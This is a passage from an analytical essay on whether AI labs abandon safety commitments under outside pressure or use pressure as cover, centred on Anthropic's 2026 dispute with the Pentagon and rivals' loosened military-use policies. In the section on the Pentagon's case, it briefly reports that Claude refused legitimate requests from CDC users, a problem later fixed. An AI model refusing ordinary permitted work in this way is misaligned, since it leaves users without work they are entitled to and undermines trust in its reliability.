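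If governments signed IMF agreements only because they needed money, those with plenty of foreign currency would not sign. Vreeland looked at 1,664 yearly observations of countries between 1951 and 1990. The country was in an IMF programme in 674 of them, and in 260 of those its reserves the year before had been above the median for the whole group. Reserves are only a rough measure of need, so some of these governments may have wanted the loan for other reasons.

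Two extreme cases are more informative. Uruguay entered an IMF agreement in 1990 despite strong reserves and a balance-of-payments surplus. Tanzania's reserves had fallen almost to nothing by 1982, but it let its agreement expire and went without a new one until 1986 because it objected to the conditions. *Why do governments and the IMF enter into agreements?* (2003) presents both countries as outliers among 7,011 yearly observations, so these cases can show that a motive exists but not how common it is.

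Governments also blame the Fund less than we might expect from this theory. Heinkelmann-Wild, Hunter and Shim (2024), in *Perfect Scapegoats?*, collected more than 800 statements about the IMF by heads of government in seven borrowing countries, covering nine programmes from 1997 to 2023. The leaders defended the Fund more often than they blamed it. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues argue that blaming the IMF makes a government look unreliable to lenders, so governments that depend heavily on outside money tend to defend it. A lab that depends on government contracts would have a similar reason not to complain in public. It has much less reason to avoid blaming its rivals, so we should expect labs to blame competition more readily than customers, whatever the real cause.

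The part of Vreeland's argument about internal politics carries over best to AI labs. A lab's chief executive may want to drop a rule that the board or the research staff would defend, and a ministry's demand can settle the argument in his favour. The "but for" test then gives an awkward result, because the company would have kept the rule without the demand, yet its leader got what he wanted. If he also invited the demand, he shares the blame for it. Outsiders should therefore ask who inside the lab wanted the change, as well as who demanded it.

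The comparison is weaker on measurement, because researchers can look up a country's reserves, but labs seldom publish enough about their finances to show how badly they needed a contract. Vreeland also points out that a government can use the Fund as a scapegoat only if the public believes it. If a lab has already blamed outsiders for several changes, fewer people may believe its next explanation.

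### Experiments on excuses

Psychologists and economists have tested more directly whether people behave worse when they have an excuse. In the best-known experiment, Dana, Weber and Kuang (*Exploiting moral wiggle room*, 2007) asked people to divide money with a stranger. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that each participant could take $6 and leave the stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. When participants could see the amounts, 74% chose the equal split.

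Another group faced the same choice of $6 or $5 for themselves, but didn't know what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case taking $6 would be better for both of them. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button. Of this group, 44% chose not to click, and 86% of those took the $6. Among those who clicked and found that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, only 25% took it. Many participants apparently wanted to avoid looking selfish, to themselves or to others, more than they wanted the stranger to have the money.

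The result has held up well, although its size varies. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments with 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that the share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies, and that some other experiments found no effect. In one study, far fewer people stayed ignorant when the information appeared by default. Some participants may also have stayed ignorant because they were inattentive rather than because they wanted an excuse.

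A lab can stay ignorant in a similar way. If Halden never asks the ministry whether a narrower exemption would be enough, it can truthfully say it knew of no alternative to deleting the rule. The fit and resistance checks can catch this, because they cover what Halden asked for as well as what it was told.

Exley's experiment is closer to cover, because the risk was real and people exaggerated it when it suited them. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (2016), she recruited 100 undergraduates and first measured how much money for the American Red Cross each considered as good as $10 for themselves. The average was $17.30 among the 57 students in her main sample. Most of the others would not give up $10 for themselves even if the charity received $30.

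The students then put a value on gambles that might pay the charity nothing. When they chose between a gamble for the charity and a certain sum for the charity, a 5% risk of paying nothing lowered the value they put on the gamble by 8%. The same risk lowered it by 32% when the certain sum was for themselves and the risk gave them a reason to keep the money.

They also became more tolerant of risk when the gamble benefited them. When their own money wasn't competing with the charity's, they marked down both kinds of gamble by about half if there was a 50% chance of getting nothing. Once it was competing, they marked down the charity's gambles by 60% and their own by only 40%. A general dislike of risk can't explain a shift in both directions. In a follow-up, Villeval and her co-authors found similar excuses when people didn't know the odds, which is closer to the position of a lab guessing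 at its rivals' plans.

Exley could detect the excuse because she saw the same people judge the same risk when it served them and when it didn't. Outsiders can sometimes make the same comparison with a lab. If Halden says it must assume the worst about its rivals when that means dropping a safeguard, they can check whether it also assumes the worst when that means paying for stronger security against theft. A lab that takes a danger seriously only when doing so saves money is behaving like Exley's students, who used risk as an excuse.

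Spiekermann also describes an experiment in which people could mislead others about how constrained they were. Ockenfels and Werner had 701 members of the public, recruited through a German newspaper, split either €1,000 or €3,000 with someone else. Giving €500 looks fair if the total is €1,000. When the recipient would never learn the total, 7.6% of people with €3,000 gave exactly €500. When the recipient would find out, only 2.6% did. Most people didn't pretend to have less than they had, but disclosure reduced this pretence by about two-thirds. That is a reason to want labs to publish the demands they receive.

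These experiments involved individuals, mostly playing for a few dollars in private. A lab's decision passes through executives, lawyers and a board, who may catch a bad excuse or help write a better one, and the stakes can be billions of dollars. So we can't use the percentages to estimate how many labs use cover, but the tendency probably exists in labs too. As Spiekermann notes, it can be unconscious, so an executive who sincerely believes the lab had no choice may still be wrong.

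### The banks that left a climate alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was a voluntary group that the United Nations convened in 2021. Its members promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. Six of the largest American banks joined and later left. Their departure resembles the AI cases in that the promise was public, politicians attacked it, and the companies that made it were competitors.

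The banks easily pass the source check. In October 2022 a group of Republican state attorneys general demanded documents from all six about their membership. Texas was also examining whether banks in the alliance were boycotting oil and gas companies, and a finding that they were could cost them business with the state. The timing is harder to interpret. The banks stayed for two more years, then all left between early December 2024 and early January 2025, just after Donald Trump won the presidential election. They may have feared what his administration would do, or seen that they could now leave with little consequence. In public they mostly promised to pursue their climate goals independently and didn't say that anyone had forced them to leave.

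The banks differ in how well their actions fit the pressure. Leaving the alliance was enough to answer complaints about membership, but in February 2025 Wells Fargo also dropped its own goal of net-zero financed emissions by 2050. The pressure explains the first step better than the second. The European banks HSBC, Barclays and UBS provide a partial comparison. They had less to fear from American state officials and stayed until the summer of 2025, which suggests that the American pressure affected the timing. But they then left too, and Barclays cited the earlier departures, explaining that without most of the global banks the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work.

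The alliance closed in October 2025, so a bank can no longer rejoin to show that it was forced to leave. An AI lab has less excuse for not reversing its change, because it can restore the old sentence to its own policy at any time.

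## What happened when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic and asked the same of its rivals?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented case of a government threatening an AI lab over a safety commitment. It reached two courts within days and produced sworn statements, private emails and a dated ultimatum, whereas the American banks never had to explain in court why they left their climate alliance. Judge Rita Lin, who ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

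### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Anthropic gave them a looser usage policy than it gave ordinary customers. By January 2026 it let them use Claude for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision.

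Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. The limits don't seem to have worried the Pentagon at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop the last two. The court record contains no threat from this period, so Anthropic seems to have made those concessions to please a customer.

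Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent the winter exchanging emails and draft contract terms with Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the talks. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

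On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom the administration now calls the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, including those with Anthropic and its rivals.

A second quarrel was over the American operation on 3 January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, and Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

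Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the same day Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pause commitment. Anthropic's head of policy later described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

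If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label designed for suppliers who might compromise military systems. It would also stop Anthropic from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other federal agency. Hegseth said he might instead obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Judge Lin pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied the company was essential to it.

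Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and told him they were "very close".

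### What refusing cost

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars.

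That forecast came from a company seeking a court order, and much of it never came true because Judge Lin suspended most of the measures in March. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew that spring, but she gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that by September the company claimed the designation had already cost it billions in lost business and hurt its reputation before a planned stock market listing.

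Most of the forecast loss depended on how far the ban reached. If the Pentagon had only stopped buying Claude, Anthropic would have lost one customer. But Hegseth, much like the imaginary ministry that threatened Halden, also told every military supplier to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence. The government later admitted that no statute authorised this part of the order. Its lawyers also interpreted the designation much more narrowly in court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they accepted that contractors could go on using Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies.

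### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's central argument is that the government, rather than a supplier, should decide how the military uses Claude. The military already has to obey the law, and it answers to an elected president and Congress. If a supplier can forbid a lawful operation, an unelected private executive has a veto over national defence. On this view, it matters little whether Anthropic's two limits are sensible. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, but it still objected to needing a company's permission.

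The Pentagon also worried that Claude might not work when soldiers relied on it. Michael told the court that in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Claude had also refused legitimate requests from government users, including some prompts in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic fixed the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency was dissatisfied.

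Anthropic replied to the first argument that it was declining to sell a product for two uses it considered unsafe or contrary to democratic values. It said it wasn't trying to make military decisions, and that the Pentagon could buy a different product. It replied to the second argument that it could not change a deployed model or switch it off. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude and decides when to install it.

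The Pentagon's argument is a strong reason for it not to buy from Anthropic. If a military expects to use a product in ways its supplier forbids, it should probably find another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch. But the argument is a much weaker reason to stop the housing finance regulator from using Claude, or to tell an aircraft-parts maker that it can't use Claude for its payroll. Those measures make more sense as a punishment, or as a warning to other labs.

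One can also reasonably object to leaving such limits to companies at all. If the law on surveillance is out of date, Congress can change it, and a limit written by Congress would bind every lab and every agency. A limit in one company's contract lasts only as long as the company wants it and the customer accepts it. Anthropic's best answer is that Congress had not acted and the Pentagon wanted the contract immediately.

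### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under two laws, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed the other case in San Francisco.

The law in the San Francisco case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from a time when Congress worried about foreign sabotage of military technology. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 26 March Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction, which suspends a measure until the court can decide the case. According to a law firm's commentary on Chambers, a legal directory, she called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" but left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers.

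Her final judgment on 27 August reached the same conclusion. She held that the law covers covert acts like hiding malicious code, not openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. The only risk assessment was a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the result. Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic, although the regulations assigned the job to the under secretary for intelligence.

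On free speech, Judge Lin applied the same kind of "but for" test used for labs, asking whether the government would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had never criticised it in public. She concluded that the government had not shown it would have. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without causing alarm, and the private talks had been polite. The government threatened a designation only after the dispute reached the press, and in his memo Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not argued it fully enough.

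The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao described AI as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

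On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The law in this case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, read it to cover the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. He reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training each version to behave in certain ways, and that its motive doesn't matter under the statute. He found that the risk remained even if Anthropic couldn't alter a model already in use, because the Pentagon would eventually need new versions.

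Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" required deception and an intent to subvert, because the statute lists it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She also warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
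|---|---|---|
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whom the statute covers | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product |
| Does a supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No, though Henderson disagreed |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
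| Notice to Anthropic | The government had to give it first | The Pentagon could give it afterwards |
| Practical effect | Blocks the § 3252 designation, the government-wide ban and the order to military suppliers | Leaves Claude excluded from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on them |

The rulings don't contradict each other on the statutes. Bot Mutiny quotes the D.C. Circuit as having "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted, but that matters less for coercion than for free speech. In both accounts, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing to give up its limits, as Hegseth had threatened. In Judge Lin's, it was also punishing the company for talking about it.

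The courts' disagreement matters more for deciding whether the threat was wrongful. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, Anthropic had no legal right to stay in the Pentagon's supply chain, and that part of the threat looks more like a customer declining to buy. But Hegseth threatened much more on 24 February than the D.C. Circuit has upheld. No court has approved the government-wide ban or the order to military suppliers.

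On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government has separately appealed against Judge Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

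### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the government cut Anthropic off. The contract excerpts OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. They also ruled out using the models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said it would keep control of its safety systems and run the models only in the cloud, with some of its security-cleared staff involved.

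Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not say that anyone had forced him to sign. He said the Pentagon shared OpenAI's opposition to mass domestic surveillance. He also asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, and he opposed its designation of Anthropic. After several days of criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment stating that nobody should intentionally use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman admitted that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

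Amodei was harsher in a memo to his staff, which the press obtained. He dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. He later apologised for the memo's tone. He was describing a competitor on the day he lost a major customer, so his account needs as much caution as OpenAI's. Even so, OpenAI's original terms did rely mostly on existing law and policy, while Anthropic wanted to rule out some uses that the law might allow. The amendment narrowed that difference on surveillance.

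xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly accepted "all lawful use" for classified work shortly before Hegseth's ultimatum, without publicly asking for limits of its own. Google reportedly agreed to "any lawful government purpose" in April. Its contract is said to describe mass domestic surveillance, and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, as uses for which its AI is not intended, while giving Google no right to veto lawful operations. A clause like that records what the supplier hopes for, but gives it little means of objecting.

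In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Their employers had accepted or would soon accept the Pentagon's term, so the brief is evidence that people inside both companies disagreed about the term.

### The seven checks

The checks apply separately to Anthropic's decision to give up most of its restrictions on military use and its decision to keep the last two. They also apply to its rivals' decisions to accept the Pentagon's term.

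| Check | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A named official, a deadline and stated penalties, all undisputed | A written demand covering all suppliers, but no known threat to any of these three |
| Timing | Gave up most restrictions before any recorded threat | xAI agreed before the ultimatum, OpenAI hours after the ban, Google about two months later |
| Fit | Conceded less than the Pentagon demanded | Accepted the demand; OpenAI and Google added wording about the disputed uses |
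| Resistance | Refused, then went to court twice | No public refusal; OpenAI negotiated and later tightened its terms |
| Comparison | Held out alone among the four | Anthropic refused and stayed in business |
| Gain | Lost government work, possibly gained public trust | Gained classified work while a rival was shut out |
| Reversal | Still keeps the two limits | Too early to judge, since the pressure has not lifted |

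Anthropic's resistance is about as convincing as this kind of evidence gets. It risked billions of dollars and the anger of a president who threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences". A lab that privately wanted to drop the limits could have accepted the deadline and blamed Hegseth, and many people would have believed it. The Pentagon accused the company of using the talks for public relations. Anthropic may well have gained some goodwill, but it could have done so with far less risk by signing under protest.

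The same evidence doesn't excuse Anthropic's earlier concessions. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions in the autumn, while the Pentagon was still an ordinary customer asking for better terms, so the Pentagon's threat the following February can't explain that decision. The decision may still have been right, for example if the restrictions got in the way of harmless work.

Among the rivals, xAI has the weakest claim to have been forced. It agreed before Hegseth is known to have threatened anyone, and there is no public sign that it wanted limits. OpenAI has a somewhat better claim because it signed on the day the government punished Anthropic, when any lab could see what might happen if it refused. Judge Lin thought other AI companies were probably the intended audience for the punishment, so OpenAI had reason to be afraid even without an explicit threat.

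But OpenAI has never said that this fear decided the matter, and it also had an obvious commercial reason to sign. It had removed its general ban on military use two years earlier, so it probably would have sold to the Pentagon in some form anyway. It is harder to tell whether it would have insisted on firmer limits without the pressure. Within days of signing, it got the Pentagon to accept new wording on surveillance, which suggests that it had some choice about the first version and could have asked for more.

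Google had two months to watch what happened to Anthropic. By April it would have known that the penalties were real, but also that a court had suspended most of them.

### What one refusal can prove

The four companies differ too much for Anthropic's survival after refusing to show that the others could have refused too. In July 2025 the Pentagon had given each of them an agreement with a ceiling of $200 million, so the sums directly at stake looked similar, but the threatened ban on dealing with military suppliers would have affected each company differently.

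Google is far bigger than Anthropic and earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it could lose every defence contract and remain very profitable. But many military suppliers also buy its advertising or cloud services, so a boycott like the one Hegseth announced could have cost Google more in total than it cost Anthropic. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which launches satellites for the government and would have risked far more than an AI contract by quarrelling with the Pentagon. OpenAI is the most similar to Anthropic, since both depend on selling access to AI models and on investors willing to wait for profits. If Anthropic could reasonably refuse, OpenAI probably could too.

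Anthropic also had much more bargaining power than a lab with a weaker model would have had. The Pentagon valued Claude enough to consider forcing Anthropic to supply it. Even after the designation, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a powerful new model it was offering for cybersecurity. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos.

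Anthropic never bore the full penalty. After about a month, the injunction protected it from the widest measures. The D.C. Circuit never suspended the narrower exclusion from Pentagon work, but the company's revenue still grew that spring. This suggests that a lab with plenty of commercial customers can survive losing the Pentagon's business, though we don't know whether it could survive losing every company that sells to the Pentagon.

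The rivals' choices also affected how much freedom Anthropic had. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic with little risk because, as he told Amodei, he had other vendors. If all four labs had insisted on the same two limits, he could hardly have excluded them all without leaving the military short of advanced AI. Each lab that accepted his term made it easier for him to punish Anthropic.

The September ruling makes it harder for the next lab to refuse. In February, a lab that thought the threats were unlawful could expect help from the courts, and Anthropic did get that help against the widest measures. A lab that faces the same demand now knows that the Pentagon can lawfully exclude it, at least until a higher court disagrees. It could argue more convincingly than OpenAI could in February that suing was not a reasonable alternative. But it would find it harder to call the exclusion wrongful,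 because a court has held that the Pentagon was entitled to impose it.

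## Were OpenAI, Google and Meta forced to drop their limits on military use?

OpenAI, Google and Meta loosened their limits on military work between January 2024 and February 2025, before Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February 2026. No demand, deadline or threatened penalty addressed to any of the three has become public, and none of them claimed to have been forced. OpenAI and Google deleted their limits, while Meta kept its ban but exempted some governments.

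### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others, for instance by developing or using weapons, but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI deleted the mention while rewriting the whole page and didn't announce the deletion. The public learned of it that week from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*.

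Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, first said the company had changed its rule because it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. Felix wouldn't say whether the new rule covered all military use, but said nobody, including a military, was allowed to use the technology to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property. A later email gave a second reason, that OpenAI wanted to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Anna Makanju, a vice-president at OpenAI, made a similar point at Davos a few days later, NBC San Diego reported. She said the old rule was essentially a blanket prohibition, which many people thought ruled out uses that OpenAI considered worthwhile.

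But OpenAI had dealt with the Pentagon while the ban was in force. In August 2023 the White House (2023) announced a two-year contest to build AI that finds and fixes flaws in important software. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon research agency that ran the contest, named OpenAI as a partner, along with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. That year the Pentagon also experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which offered them under its own terms, according to a Wired report summarised in Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*.

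After the deletion OpenAI sought defence customers. *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) described its partnership with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps government agencies buy from private companies. OpenAI's GPT-4 was also central to a deal in which Microsoft and Palantir, a data company with many military contracts, offered AI services to defence and intelligence agencies. That October OpenAI (2024) still said its policies prohibited anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. Six weeks later it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to detect and respond to dangerous drones (Axios, *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan*, 2024). In June 2025 it announced a Pentagon pilot worth up to $200 million.

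OpenAI's wording kept changing too. Its *Usage policies* (2025) banned the development, procurement or use of weapons, and banned national security work "without our review and approval", implying that it might approve some. In February 2026, about two weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, OpenAI put ChatGPT on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform for unclassified work. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company accepted "all lawful uses" there after months of deliberation over how employees would react.

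In July 2026 OpenAI published a set of principles, introduced in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without appropriate human judgement, but not offensive military operations. They allow some help with choosing targets, subject to closer scrutiny. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, still generally bans weapons work but lets the company grant exceptions to particular partners.

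The well-known edit of January 2024 was probably not OpenAI's largest concession. At the time, Felix was still promising that no military could use the technology to injure anyone. The 2026 principles allow some uses that involve force, provided that humans exercise judgement and remain accountable. OpenAI reached that position through a series of smaller changes over two and a half years.

### Google's list of applications it would not pursue

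Google's limits began with a staff revolt over Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against Google's involvement in April 2018, and dozens resigned the next month, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google did not renew the contract. In June it published its AI Principles, in which Google promised not to design or deploy AI for:

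- technologies likely to cause overall harm, with a proviso that where there was a material risk, Google would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed it
- weapons, or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people
- surveillance that goes against international norms
- anything whose purpose conflicts with international law or human rights

Google's principles never excluded military customers. The company wrote that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It later joined Amazon in a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI tools to Israel's government and military, and more than 1,500 workers at the two companies signed a letter of protest. In 2024, Google fired dozens of employees who had protested against an Israeli military contract (Nusca,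 2025, *Google’s AI views evolve in an ‘increasingly complex geopolitical landscape’*).

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) used screenshots of the old page to show what had been removed. In the new text, Google promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

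When journalists asked for an explanation, a spokesperson referred them to *Responsible AI*, a Google blog post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president. Hassabis and Manyika announced an update to the principles without mentioning that the list was gone. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies now published frameworks for developing it safely. They also described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should build AI that "supports national security".

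Google kept parts of two of the four promises. Hassabis and Manyika wrote that the company would still assess whether benefits substantially outweighed risks, and would stay consistent with international law and human rights. They did not replace the specific promises about weapons and surveillance. Google received its own $200 million Pentagon agreement that July, and its Gemini model was on GenAI.mil by February 2026.

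### Meta's exception for allies

Meta lets people download its Llama models and run them on their own computers. Its acceptable use policy prohibited using them for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", but Meta had few ways to enforce this against anyone who already had a copy.

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) that six researchers had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool meant to gather intelligence and help commanders make decisions. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Chinese army's main research academy. ChatBIT's training data included only 100,000 military dialogues, a small number for a language model, and Reuters couldn't confirm how well it worked. Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, said any use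 by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke the company's policy.

Three days later Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) listed 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Some of the work was routine, such as summarising aircraft maintenance documents, but Scale AI was adapting Llama for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. According to NDTV, Meta also confirmed that it would give similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

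Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that an American company should support the security of America and its closest allies. He also expected one open-source standard for AI to emerge worldwide, and he wanted it to be American rather than Chinese. He did not mention any government request.

Meta never repealed its ban on military use, which is still in the policy for Llama 4, released in 2025. Armies outside the exempted countries still break the rules if they use Llama, though Meta can do little about it.

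### Looking for a threat

The Pentagon was interested in OpenAI's models before January 2024, but its interest alone wasn't a threat. In November 2023 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, said in a speech that most AI products then available were not mature enough to comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles. It seems very unlikely that a department with those doubts would have punished OpenAI for withholding a chatbot.

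Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 looks more like official pressure, since he issued it 11 days before Meta's announcement. But it directed the US government to act, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024). OpenAI welcomed the memorandum the day it came out and suggested further work it could do for the government, including logistics and translation.

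Google has the best case for having felt political pressure. It changed its principles in February 2025, two weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended. It dropped its diversity hiring targets at about the same time, so it may have been adjusting to the new administration. But Trump's main action on AI so far had been to revoke Biden's order on safety practices, which left companies with fewer obligations, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted. The government had also not yet punished any lab for limiting military use, whereas OpenAI in February 2026 had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

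Some reporters linked Meta's announcement to the Reuters story because of the timing, and Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* suggested that the story might explain the sudden move. The story may have influenced the date or the patriotic tone, but it probably didn't cause the decision. Lockheed Martin had already built Llama into its systems, and Oracle and Scale AI were already developing tools with it, which Meta could hardly have arranged over a weekend.

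### Did the changes go further than they had to?

OpenAI had a reason to change its policy, because its published ban on military use appeared to forbid a project it had publicly joined, building cybersecurity tools with DARPA. But that project needed at most an exception for cyber defence. Google's 2018 principles offered a model for one, since they listed the kinds of military work Google would do as well as the weapons it would not build. OpenAI instead lifted the ban on every kind of military work that didn't involve weapons, injury or destruction. If it mainly wanted clarity, replacing an explicit ban with a general rule against harm was an odd way to get it, especially when its spokesperson wouldn't explain what the rule covered.

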